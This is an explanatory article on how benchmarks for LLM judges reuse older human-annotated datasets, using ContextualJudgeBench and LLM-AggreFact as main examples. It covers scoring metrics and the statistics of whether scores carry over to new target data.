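# Coverage limits of repurposed annotated datasets in benchmarks for LLM judges

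## What is a benchmark for LLM judges, and why is it built from old annotations?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended answers. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the operation as $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where the judge $J$ takes one or more candidate answers and returns a result $R$, which can be a score, a ranking or a choice. With one candidate the judgment is pointwise (does the document support this answer?), and with two it is pairwise (which answer is better?). Developers also train models on judges' feedback, so those models can learn the judges' mistakes.

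A judge benchmark is a set of items that researchers use to measure how good an LLM judge is. Each item has a gold label, the verdict treated as correct, which usually comes from a human annotator. Many judge benchmarks take their items or labels from source datasets, which other researchers annotated earlier, often for a different purpose.

### One test item

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes an item about the NBA draft, the yearly event at which American basketball teams pick new players. The question is who has the number one pick this year. The context, the text that the answer should be based on, is a passage about the 2015 draft. Both candidate answers say that the Minnesota Timberwolves won the lottery for the first pick. Answer A adds that the first pick was Karl-Anthony Towns. Answer B adds that the Los Angeles Lakers had the second pick and that this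 gave them the number one pick in 2018, which nobody can verify from the passage. The gold label is A, so a judge that prefers B gets the item wrong.

This item tests faithfulness, meaning that the context supports every factual statement in an answer. Faithfulness differs from truth because, as Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SUMMAC*, a summary can add correct background information and still be inconsistent with its document. *TRUE* (2022) applies the same strict standard, on the grounds that people with different knowledge and beliefs will disagree about what is true of the world, while the text is fixed.

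Completeness means that an answer contains the information it should. An answer that named only the Timberwolves would be faithful to the passage, but less complete than Answer A if the reader also needed to know whom they picked.

### How to score a judge

Many judges change their verdict when the same two answers swap places. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), which covers 26 models judging code, reports that all of them were sensitive to changes such as the order of the answers. Testers therefore often run each pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge picks the right answer both times. The share of pairs that earn credit is called consistent accuracy. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs and is right in both orders on 55, right in one order on 25, and wrong in both on 20. Its consistent accuracy is 55%, while its ordinary accuracy, over all 200 verdicts, is (110 + 25) / 200 = 67.5%. A judge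 that guesses at random has a consistent accuracy of 25% on average. A judge that always picks the first answer has a consistent accuracy of zero, although its ordinary accuracy is 50%.

How good a score is depends on whether a paper reports consistent accuracy or plain pairwise accuracy, because the two have different chance levels. OpenAI's o1, the best model Xu and colleagues tested in early 2025, scored 55.3% consistent accuracy on their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, which is more than twice the chance level. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports plain pairwise accuracy on the same benchmark, where chance is 50% and a score of 55% would be close to guessing.

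Pointwise tests have a different problem, which is that one verdict can be far more common than the other. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues pooled, the share of faithful summaries runs from 6.6% to 90.6%. A judge that calls everything faithful would have an accuracy of 90.6% on one dataset and 6.6% on another without having read a word of either. Balanced accuracy removes this effect by averaging the accuracy on faithful items and the accuracy on unfaithful ones:

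$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here $TP$ and $FN$ are the faithful items that the judge gets right and wrong, and $TN$ and $FP$ are the unfaithful items that it gets right and wrong. If 906 of 1,000 items are faithful, a judge that gets 860 of the faithful items and 47 of the 94 unfaithful ones right has a plain accuracy of 90.7%, almost the same as the 90.6% from always answering "faithful". Its balanced accuracy is (94.9% + 50%) / 2, or about 72.5%. Guessing or always giving the same verdict would result in a balanced accuracy of 50%.

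Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters, here a judge and a human, agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed share of agreement is $p_o$. The expected share, $p_e$, is what the raters would reach if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Say a human and a judge each call 80 of 100 answers faithful, and they agree on 84 answers. Then $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. If each had called only 50 answers faithful, $p_e$ would be 0.5, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) rates judges by kappa and also compares them with human raters, counting a judge as within the human range if it lies no more than one standard deviation away. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, is commonly used to describe how well the annotators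 who produced the gold labels agreed with each other.

### From pooled summaries to judge benchmarks

Researchers were pooling old annotations before LLM judges existed. Around 2020, they were building detectors, mostly small trained models, to find summaries that contradicted their article or added information that wasn't in it. They tended to publish each new detector with a new dataset for one task, which made the detectors hard to compare. Laban and colleagues took the six largest datasets of summaries with human consistency labels, converted them to one format (a document, a summary, and the label consistent or inconsistent), and released the result as SummaC. All six datasets drew on the same two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

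In 2022, *TRUE* widened the range by combining 11 datasets from four tasks: summarization, dialogue based on a given text, fact verification and paraphrasing. It has about 105,000 examples, again each with a yes-or-no label. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built AggreFact on top of SummaC in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. They dropped one of SummaC's six datasets, changed how they read the labels of another, and added four, for a total of nine. They also sorted the summaries by how modern the model that wrote them was.

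LLM-AggreFact followed in 2024, when large language models usually generated the text to be checked and had become serious candidates for checking it. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists ten datasets. Two are the parts of AggreFact with the newest generators, and most of the others contain answers from language models and search engines. The maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth, according to their page *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

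SummaC, TRUE and AggreFact all include annotators' labels from two summarization datasets, FRANK and SummEval, and LLM-AggreFact includes part of AggreFact. A detector that does well on all four benchmarks has therefore passed fewer than four independent tests.

Benchmarks built for LLM judges also reuse data, though not always human verdicts on answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* from three hard question sets with answer keys: MMLU-Pro (college-level exam questions), LiveBench (reasoning and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They sampled several answers to each question from one model, GPT-4o, and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then paired a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The gold labels for the resulting 350 pairs come from the answer keys rather than anyone's preferences. They also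 note that RewardBench, a widely used test of the reward models that guide training, pools more than ten earlier datasets. ContextualJudgeBench applies the pairwise format to faithfulness and completeness, using existing human annotations for part of its 2,000 pairs.

### How common reuse is

The best figures on reuse come from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and found 2,189 that matched their keywords. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, so the percentages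 are somewhat imprecise.

Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed, or about 190, take at least some of their items from an existing benchmark. Most of these also include other material, and only 7.7% of all the benchmarks have another benchmark as their sole source. Overall, 39.3% used convenience sampling, which means choosing datasets because they are easy to get. This includes 12.3% that relied on it entirely and 27.0% that did so in part.

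The paper's recommendations give a different figure for reuse, 38.2%, as the share of benchmarks that reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams. In the results, 38.2% is the share that uses human exams and other pre-existing sources, and reused benchmarks are counted separately. This section uses the 42.6% figure because it counts only one category. The recommendations also give 27.0% as the total for convenience sampling, but in the results it is in addition to the 12.3%.

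These percentages cover benchmarks of every kind, so they are not a rate for judge benchmarks. They may well understate how common the practice is overall, because the reviewers excluded papers that only repackaged or slightly altered combinations of earlier benchmarks, which could rule out some pooled benchmarks similar to SummaC. The review also found that 17.1% of the benchmarks score answers at least partly with an LLM judge.

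### The case for reuse

One reason to reuse old annotations is that new ones take a lot of work. An annotator has to read a whole document before checking a summary of it. Laban and colleagues note that dataset builders often reduce this reading by having annotators label several summaries of the same document, and they cite earlier work that needed as many as eight annotators per item to reach high agreement. In one of their six source datasets, the creators labelled the test data themselves after crowd workers showed low agreement.

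*MiniCheck* reports that three of its authors needed about 1 minute and 40 seconds per item to label 80 items from a synthetic training set whose documents average under 200 words. Even with documents this short, their agreement was only moderate to substantial, with kappas of 0.51 and 0.70 on the two halves of the sample. At that pace, one pass through the roughly 13,000 test items in the original LLM-AggreFact would take about 360 hours, and three annotators per item would need more than 1,000. The actual time would be longer, because the documents in one of LLM-AggreFact's sources average more than 1,800 words.

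Long contexts make annotation even harder. Xu and colleagues observe that an annotator must understand a long and perhaps specialized text before judging the answer. Some contexts in their benchmark run to nearly 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). More money doesn't fully solve this. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, a benchmark for judging long reasoning in medicine, law and academic review, Zhao, Hu and colleagues warn that human annotators may miss subtle flaws in lengthy reasoning chains.

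Reuse also provides variety that one team could hardly produce alone. LLM-AggreFact contains answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields, summaries of interviews and city council meetings that linguists checked sentence by sentence, and responses from four generative search engines. *TRUE* also argues for pooling because the quality of the ratings varies between datasets, so a conclusion based on eleven of them depends less on the weaknesses of any one. When everybody tests on the same items, a difference between two judges can't be due to one having had an easier test.

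Bean and colleagues still prefer new data to reused data, because reuse gives researchers less control over what the benchmark measures and fewer choices of task and metric, and because models may already have seen the material in training. They add that a small, carefully sampled dataset can be a more valid measure than a large one. That is a serious objection to pooling whatever data is available, but it has less force where labeling requires scarce experts and hours of reading. In those cases, the realistic alternative to reuse is often a benchmark too small to measure any one kind of error well, or one whose gold labels come from another model.

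There are good reasons to build these benchmarks from existing annotations, but those reasons don't establish how widely the scores apply. In the first LLM-AggreFact results, from 2024, the eight large language models had average balanced accuracies between 66.2% and 75.3%, a spread of about nine points. GPT-4, which had the highest average, scored 59.2% on one source and 87.8% on another, a spread of almost 29 points. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison shows how much a score can depend on where the items come from.

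Suppose a hospital wants a judge to check German summaries of discharge letters. These summaries are its target data, the cases on which it will use the judge, and LLM-AggreFact contains nothing like them. The hospital can look up a judge's average score over eleven datasets that other people labelled for other reasons. What can it conclude from that average about its own summaries?

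## How are existing annotations turned into test items for judges?

The answer to the hospital's question depends partly on how the benchmark's builders turned annotations into test items. Builders use only some of the ratings and often add material of their own. ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu and colleagues released in March 2025, is a useful example because they list the sources and method for each part. It has 2,000 pairs of responses in eight splits of 244 to 255 pairs each. Five splits contain answers to questions, where the context usually comes from a search system, and three contain summaries.

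### The order of the criteria

Annotators usually rate one answer at a time, but a pair needs a winner. If one answer is more complete and the other more faithful, separate ratings don't settle which is better. Xu and colleagues settle it with a fixed order:

1. Refusal: if only one answer declines to answer, it wins when the context lacks the necessary information and loses when the context contains it.
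2. Faithfulness: if both answers attempt the question, the more faithful one wins.
3. Completeness: if they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. Conciseness: if they are also equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

Each split tests one of these criteria. The judges' instructions explain the order, but they don't name the criterion that decides a particular pair.

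To check whether people rank answers this way, Xu and colleagues looked at 411 pairs of summaries from the InstruSum dataset. Annotators had given each summary a yes-or-no score for factuality, scores from 1 to 5 for missing and for irrelevant information, and a separate overall score. The summary with the higher overall score counted as the winner. Of the winners, 94% were at least as factual as the loser, 89% had less missing information and 74% had less irrelevant information. In the 301 pairs with equal factuality, 91% of the winners were more complete and 79% were more concise.

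The 94% is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes ties. Only 110 of the 411 pairs differed in factuality. The less factual summary won about 25 times (6% of 411), so annotators preferred the more factual one in about 85 of those 110 pairs, or a little over three quarters. In the rest, they preferred a summary that ContextualJudgeBench would treat as the wrong choice. The study therefore supports the order as a rule of thumb, but not as a strict rule. It also contains no refusals or question answering, so it gives no direct evidence for the first step or for five of the eight splits. A strict order can still be reasonable for a hospital that considers an invented diagnosis worse than a missing one. Xu and colleagues note that the right criteria often depend on the user's priorities.

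### Three ways to make a pair

When annotators had already rated several answers to the same request, Xu and colleagues paired two that differed clearly on the criterion. When there were no usable ratings, they had a language model produce one or both answers. The model either wrote a new answer of a requested kind, such as a refusal or an unfaithful answer, or edited an existing one, for example by removing important details.

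The test items come from eleven datasets. LFRQA contains long, human-written answers that cite passages. LFQA also has long answers, and MRQA is a collection of reading comprehension tests with short answers. FaithEval supplies questions that the given context doesn't answer. In QA-Feedback and RAGTruth, annotators marked errors in answers that models had written from retrieved passages. InstruSum, UniSumEval, FineSurE, FineSumFact, LongformFact and part of RAGTruth contain rated summaries.

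| Split | Source datasets | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable questions | LFRQA | The dataset's own answer | Refusal written to order |
| Refusal, unanswerable questions | FaithEval | Refusal written to order | Invented answer written to order |
| Faithfulness, questions | LFRQA, LFQA, MRQA | The dataset's own answer | Unfaithful answer written to order |
| | QA-Feedback, RAGTruth | Rated faithful | Rated unfaithful |
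| Faithfulness, summaries | InstruSum, UniSumEval, FineSurE, FineSumFact, LongformFact, RAGTruth | Faithfulness score of 0.75 or more | Lower faithfulness score |
| Completeness, questions | LFRQA | The dataset's own answer | Same answer with details removed and others expanded |
| | QA-Feedback | No missing information marked | Missing information marked |
| Completeness, summaries | InstruSum, UniSumEval, FineSurE | Faithful, higher completeness score | Faithful, lower completeness score |
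| Conciseness, questions | LFRQA | The dataset's own answer | Same answer with quotations added |
| | QA-Feedback | No irrelevant or repeated material marked | Such material marked |
| Conciseness, summaries | InstruSum, UniSumEval | Faithful and complete, more concise | Faithful and complete, less concise |

All 745 summary pairs are based on human annotations, while each of the 500 refusal pairs has at least one answer that a model wrote on request. The other 755 pairs are a mixture. Under the 0.75 threshold, the better summary in a faithfulness pair only has to be clearly more faithful than the other one, not fully faithful.

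Two refusal pairs show what models produce when prompted for a specific kind of answer. The first question is how to add a line break in a cell in Excel for Mac. The passages list the keyboard shortcuts, and the better answer, from LFRQA, repeats them. For the worse answer, a model was prompted to refuse and to name specific missing information, even if the context contained part of it. It wrote that the passages didn't cover different versions of macOS and Excel. The second question is how many feet lower the largest lake in New Hampshire is than Lake Kanasatka. The passages give no elevations. In the worse answer, the model notes this, then adds two elevations that aren't in the passages and calculates a difference of six feet. Some readers might find that more useful than a plain refusal, but it is wrong by the strict definition of faithfulness.

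The pairs from LFRQA, LFQA and MRQA rely on the dataset's own answer being correct and faithful. If that answer contains an unsupported statement, the gold label may be wrong, and a careful judge would lose credit for noticing the error. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by manually reviewing the question-answering pairs for faithfulness.

Four splits use LFRQA, and in all four the better answer is LFRQA's human-written one and the worse is a model's text. A judge that could tell human writing from a model's could get these pairs right without reading the context. The low scores on completeness and conciseness in 2025 suggest that judges weren't doing this then, but a judge trained on such pairs might learn to.

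### From a rating to a test item

Suppose annotators read an article about a flood and rate four summaries of it on InstruSum's scales, where higher scores are better. The article and ratings are invented.

| Summary | Factual? | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| C | No | 5 | 4 |
| D | Yes | 3 | 4 |

Summary B is accurate but leaves out the cost of the damage and the number of people who had to leave their homes. It can form a pair with each of the other three:

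- With C, it can become a faithfulness item. B is the right choice because C contains an error, even though C covers far more of the article.
- With A, it can become a completeness item. Both are factual and A is much more complete, so B is now the wrong choice.
- With D, it probably drops out. Both are factual and their completeness differs by only one point, whereas Xu and colleagues want one answer to be "significantly" more complete. They give no number for that difference.

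B can't enter the conciseness split at all, because both summaries there need full marks for completeness.

If the builders choose A and B, the finished item contains the request, the article, the two summaries and the label A, but not the ratings. A judge that picks A has ranked the two summaries correctly, but it might not recognize B as inadequate if it saw B alone. The hospital would usually have only one summary of each discharge letter, so it needs a judge that can recognize an inadequate summary without comparing it to another.

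Pairing also changes which cases a benchmark includes. An article with only one rated summary can't supply a pair. Dropping near-ties makes the labels more reliable, since a second group of annotators could easily reverse a one-point difference, but it also removes many of the hardest comparisons. Those comparisons matter to a developer choosing between two similar versions of a system, who will probably find the judge less accurate than a benchmark of clear differences suggests.

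Unlike the other pairs, the completeness pairs exclude unfaithful answers, so that the two answers in each pair would differ only in completeness. Xu and colleagues also kept the two answers similar in length outside the conciseness splits, because judges tend to favor longer answers. In the completeness split for summaries, the better answers average 93 tokens and the worse ones 89. In the split for questions, the better answers are shorter, at 98 tokens against 113, because the editing prompt called for replacing the missing details with elaboration on other points. Controlling length prevents a judge from succeeding just by picking the longer answer, but it also makes the pairs less typical, since a more complete answer will often be longer.

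Some texts supply several pairs. For example, the 244 conciseness pairs for summaries come from 117 texts. The counts of distinct texts in the eight splits add up to 1,697, but the whole benchmark has 1,537 distinct texts, so some appear in more than one split. A judge that misunderstands one text can therefore get several items wrong, and the benchmark's 2,000 pairs provide somewhat less independent evidence than 2,000 pairs from different texts would.

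*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* shows how much material this kind of procedure can discard. Its benchmark starts with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question has six versions of the context, and four models answered every version, for a total of 2,400 answers. A language model, rather than human annotators, rated them. Four answers make six pairs, so there were 3,600 possible comparisons. The rule for choosing a winner resembles that of Xu and colleagues, with correctness added before completeness and conciseness left out. About two thirds of the comparisons were ties, which left 1,220 pairs:

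| What decides the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Whether to answer or refuse | 957 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

Completeness determines which answer in a pair is better only if the two answers tie on every earlier criterion, so only two such pairs remain in the test set.

The two answers in each of this legal benchmark's refusal pairs also tend to differ greatly in length. When the context contains the answer, the preferred answers average 94 tokens and the refusals 11. When it doesn't, the preferred refusals average 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104. These differences affected what a model could learn from the pairs. Ministral-8B, a small open model, was 59.3% accurate on the benchmark before training. Training on the original legal pairs together with pairs from ContextualJudgeBench raised its accuracy to 66.0%. When the researchers rewrote answers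 in the legal pairs to make the lengths more similar, accuracy after training reached 84.9%.

### The results in 2025

Xu and colleagues tested nine general models and eleven dedicated judges, which are models trained specifically to evaluate answers. The best dedicated judge, SFRJudge-70B, had an average consistent accuracy of 51.4%, compared with 55.3% for o1. Some of the same researchers had helped train SFRJudge-70B. A general reasoning model of the same size, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, also scored 51.4%.

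These were o1's scores on each criterion:

| Criterion | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

On the refusal splits, o1 scored 96.0% when the question was answerable and 48.4% when it wasn't. With about 250 pairs per split, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so most of these differences are too large to be chance.

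The 15.3% is well below the 25% that guessing would give, so o1 tended to prefer the wordier answer. This preference came mostly from the instructions. When the prompt named the criterion for the split, o1's score on those pairs rose to 64.3% and its average to 63.1%, but its faithfulness and completeness scores changed by two points at most. So the low average partly reflects trouble applying four criteria in order, but that doesn't explain the errors on faithfulness and completeness.

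It is also unclear why o1 did so much better on faithfulness for questions than for summaries. The summary pairs have contexts about four times as long on average, and their errors are natural, while many of the errors in the question pairs are planted. Because the task, context length and type of error all differ, comparing the two scores can't separate their effects.

A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, it might choose the more complete summary because it wrongly identifies an error in the other one. Xu and colleagues tested for this with six models that explain their verdicts, though o1 wasn't among them. GPT-4o checked whether the explanation for each correct verdict relied mainly on the criterion the split was meant to test. When only the verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, consistent accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on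 average. The models usually gave the right reason on refusal and faithfulness pairs, but often didn't on completeness and conciseness pairs.

The 20 points are a rough estimate. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, and GPT-4o, which scored only 45.8% on the benchmark, may have misread some explanations. But identifying the criterion in a short explanation is easier than comparing two answers against a long text, so GPT-4o was probably more accurate at this task than on the benchmark.

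### Scores since then

In *RAGferee* (September 2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues had several models answer questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages, and made 4,000 training pairs from the results. They used these pairs to train reward models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. The largest model did best, scoring 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, but its score fell to 56.9% when it was trained without the passages.

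The reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect it. Its 75.2% is therefore a plain pairwise accuracy, not a consistent accuracy like o1's 55.3%. An approximate conversion is possible because Xu and colleagues also report how often o1 was right in at least one of the two orders, which was 68.3%. A pair that o1 got right in both orders counts in both figures, and a pair that it got right in one order counts in only one of them. Half of their sum is therefore o1's ordinary accuracy over all verdicts:

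$$\frac{55.3 + 68.3}{2} = 61.8\%$$

The reward model's lead over o1 is about 13 points by this measure, instead of the 20 that the published scores suggest.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026) reports the latest scores on ContextualJudgeBench. The best model, a version of Ministral-8B, had a pairwise accuracy of 72.7%. Its training data included 1,600 of the benchmark's own pairs, and the test used 373 of the other 400. The remaining 27 exceeded the length limit, so the test excluded some of the longest cases. Most of the improvement came from learning when a refusal is right, as accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 78%. On completeness, the trained model scored 50.0% for questions and 44.7% for summaries, which is no better than guessing.

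These tests cover open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and no scores for the frontier models of 2026 appear to be public. Results on JudgeBench, the benchmark with answer keys, suggest that those models would do much better than o1 did. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported a consistent accuracy of 84.9% for GPT-5. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) reported 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, after combining the verdicts from both orders. The 55.3% is therefore a poor guide to what current judges can do. However, JudgeBench doesn't test whether judges can tell if a supplied text supports an answer, so its scores can't show how much judges have improved at assessing faithfulness and completeness.

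### Which claims the stated limitation affects

Xu and colleagues write that reusing annotated datasets, particularly for faithfulness and completeness, leaves them "constrained by their coverage". They add that their observations may therefore not hold beyond the original distribution, and that most of their sources are in English.

The results on these 2,000 pairs are enough to support some claims. o1 failed to choose the right answer in at least one of the two orders on about 45% of the pairs, which shows that a strong model of early 2025 could not be relied on as a judge in every setting. The comparisons between judges also hold for these pairs, since every judge saw the same ones.

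The limitation does matter when 55.3% is used to estimate how often o1 would be right about summaries or search-based answers in general. The average gives each split almost equal weight, and nothing suggests that refusals, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness matter equally often in practice. The ranking of judges could also change if the target data contained more cases where the leading judge is weak.

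It also affects the claim that evaluation becomes harder further down the order of criteria. All nine general models scored lower on completeness than on faithfulness for questions, but higher on completeness for summaries. The pattern therefore does not hold even across the two halves of the benchmark, which use different sources and different methods of making pairs. The same caution applies to Xu and colleagues' finding that a majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, because they tested it only on this benchmark.

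The benchmark contains no decisions by AI agents, and its faithfulness items don't test whether the supplied text is true. But the announcement from Salesforce, the software company where Xu and colleagues did this work, presents the benchmark's criteria as a way to ensure that agents make decisions in line with "ethical standards and real-world facts".

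## When does a score on reused data carry over to other data?

A benchmark score is useful to the hospital only if the judge would do about as well on the hospital's own German summaries. To see when that is likely, sort the cases a judge might see into types, such as summaries with a wrong dose, summaries with an invented symptom and summaries without errors. Write $p(g)$ for the share of cases that belong to type $g$, and $a(g)$ for the judge's accuracy on that type. The judge's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

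$$\text{Acc} = \sum_g p(g)\,a(g)$$

The score carries over if each case type has the same share in the benchmark as in the target data and the judge is equally accurate on it in both. It may not carry over if the benchmark contains the same types in different proportions, lacks a type that occurs in the target data (a missing case type), or has gold labels that follow a different definition of a correct verdict. Researchers call such differences distribution shift.

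### A different mix of cases

Suppose judge A is right on 90% of the errors typical of old generators, but on only 60% of those typical of new ones. Judge B is right on 80% and 75%. If 80% of the errors in a benchmark are old, A scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84 and B scores 0.79. If the hospital uses a current model to write its summaries, perhaps only 20% of the errors there are of the old kind:

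| Share of old errors | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The judges are the same in every row, but A loses 18 points from top to bottom and B only 3. The order flips where old errors make up 60% of the mix, because A's 10-point lead on old errors then balances B's 15-point lead on new ones. A change of mix could not reverse the order if one judge were better on both kinds of error. These numbers are invented, but AggreFact, which sorts summaries by how modern their generators were, is a real case of a changing mix.

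A tester who knows each error type's share of the target data can correct for the mix by reweighting. Each item's weight is its type's share of the target data divided by that type's share of the benchmark. Here, old errors get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and new errors get 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Judge A's weighted score is 0.66, which is the correct value for the target data.

The price is precision. With 1,000 items, 800 old and 200 new, the effective number of items is

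$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(800 \times 0.25 + 200 \times 4)^2}{800 \times 0.25^2 + 200 \times 4^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{3{,}250} \approx 308$$

Four fifths of the new estimate depends on only 200 items, so the 1,000 items give about as much precision as 308 drawn directly from the target data. The margin of error for judge A grows from about two points to about five.

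Reweighting becomes much less reliable when the two datasets barely overlap. *Mandoline* (2021), which proposes a method of reweighting labelled data, includes a simulation of this with 10,000 points in each dataset. Every target point had a feature irrelevant to the answer, but only a small share of the benchmark points had it. A common method, which trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and derives the weights from it, gave enormous weights to those few benchmark points. When they were rare enough, the reweighted estimate was worse than the uncorrected one. A tester therefore has to define case types using only differences that affect the judge's accuracy.

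### A missing case type

Reweighting can't help with a type of case that the benchmark lacks, because there are no examples of it to weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives the general condition that every type of case in the target data must have some minimum probability in the source data. Otherwise, even unlimited source data may not determine the error on the target without further assumptions.

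What remains is a range. If a share $m$ of the target data is of missing types, and the judge's accuracy on the rest is $a$, then

$$(1-m)\,a \;\le\; \text{Acc} \;\le\; (1-m)\,a + m$$

The lower limit assumes that the judge gets every missing case wrong, and the upper limit assumes that it gets every one right. If 30% of the target is missing and the judge's accuracy on the rest is 0.85, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.595 to 0.895. The width of this range equals $m$, the share of the target that is missing, so adding more items of the types already present doesn't narrow it.

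Assumptions can narrow the range of possible scores. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) addresses the related problem of predicting the results of one way of making decisions from records of another. It splits the answer into a part the data determine and a part they don't, then limits the second part by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. The hospital could assume that its judge does at least as well as a coin flip on the missing cases, which would raise the lower limit from 0.595 to 0.745. But even that assumption can fail. On the conciseness pairs for questions in ContextualJudgeBench, o1 scored 15.3%, where guessing gives 25%.

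### A different meaning of the label

Two projects may label the same summary differently, for example if one accepts correct background information and the other calls it unfaithful. Suppose a judge has an accuracy of 0.85 on a benchmark, and a hospital's definition of faithfulness would reverse the yes-or-no label on 10% of the items. Under the hospital's definition, the judge's accuracy could be as low as 0.75, if it got all those items right under the old labels, or as high as 0.95, if it got them all wrong. Reweighting the items doesn't fix this, because those labels would still be wrong by the hospital's definition.

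Putting the hospital's definition in the judge's prompt may not be enough to make the judge apply it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges that decide whether a user's request is safe. They kept the request the same but changed the safety policy in the prompt so that the correct verdict changed. The judges mostly kept applying the notion of safety they had learned in training, though they made better use of new facts, such as the meaning of recent slang. Developers train models heavily on safety, so judges may be more flexible about faithfulness, but the hospital shouldn't assume this.

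### Clear cases and borderline cases

Even a benchmark with the right types of cases in the right proportions can mislead if its cases are easier than those in the other data. In medicine, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent how well a diagnostic test will work in practice if the study includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases are a matter of degree, and that tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the line between sick and healthy. A study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers includes few such people, so the test seems more accurate than it is.

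They give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. The first study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of the infections and correctly clears 97% of the other patients. In the general population, those figures are 72% and 92%. A family doctor tests 1,000 patients with coughs and sore throats, of whom 100 have a bacterial infection. The first study's figures predict 97 correct positive results and 27 false ones, so a positive result would be right 78% of the time. The population figures predict 72 of each, so a positive result would be right only half the time.

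Unfaithfulness, like disease, is often a matter of degree. A summary may name the wrong drug, or it may say that a patient "recovered" where the letter says "improved". A judge that catches nearly all the wrong drugs may miss many of the subtler changes. Balanced accuracy corrects for how many items are unfaithful, but not for how obvious their errors are. Pairs chosen for a clear difference in quality, as in ContextualJudgeBench, are likely to affect a judge's score in the same way that the orthopaedic patients affected the infection test's score.

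### More datasets or more items?

In practice, nobody can list every type of case, how common it is, and how accurate the judge is on it. An alternative is to treat each source dataset as one sample of the conditions a judge might encounter, and measure how much the judge's accuracy varies between datasets.

Suppose a benchmark pools six datasets of 1,000 items each, and a judge's accuracies on them are 0.84, 0.79, 0.73, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.65. The mean is 0.75. If the tester treats the 6,000 items as one random sample, the 95% margin of error is

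$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{6{,}000}} \approx 0.01$$

This margin is right for predicting the judge's accuracy on new items from the same six datasets. The hospital's summaries are more like a seventh dataset, and for that the tester needs a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the accuracy on a new dataset. With $K$ datasets, a mean accuracy $\bar a$ and a standard deviation $s$ between the datasets, a simple version is

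$$\bar a \pm t_{K-1}\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K}} = 0.75 \pm 2.57 \times 0.076 \times 1.08 = 0.75 \pm 0.21$$

The interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.96. The factor $t_{K-1}$, here 2.57, accounts for estimating the spread from only six numbers. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter introduced intervals of this kind for combining medical studies in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009). Their formula gives a slightly wider interval, about 0.53 to 0.97.

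With ten times as many items in each dataset, the margin for the pooled items would shrink to less than 0.004, but the prediction interval would hardly change. With 24 datasets that varied as much as these six, the prediction interval would narrow to between 0.59 and 0.91. It would never shrink to a single value, because the judge's true performance differs between datasets.

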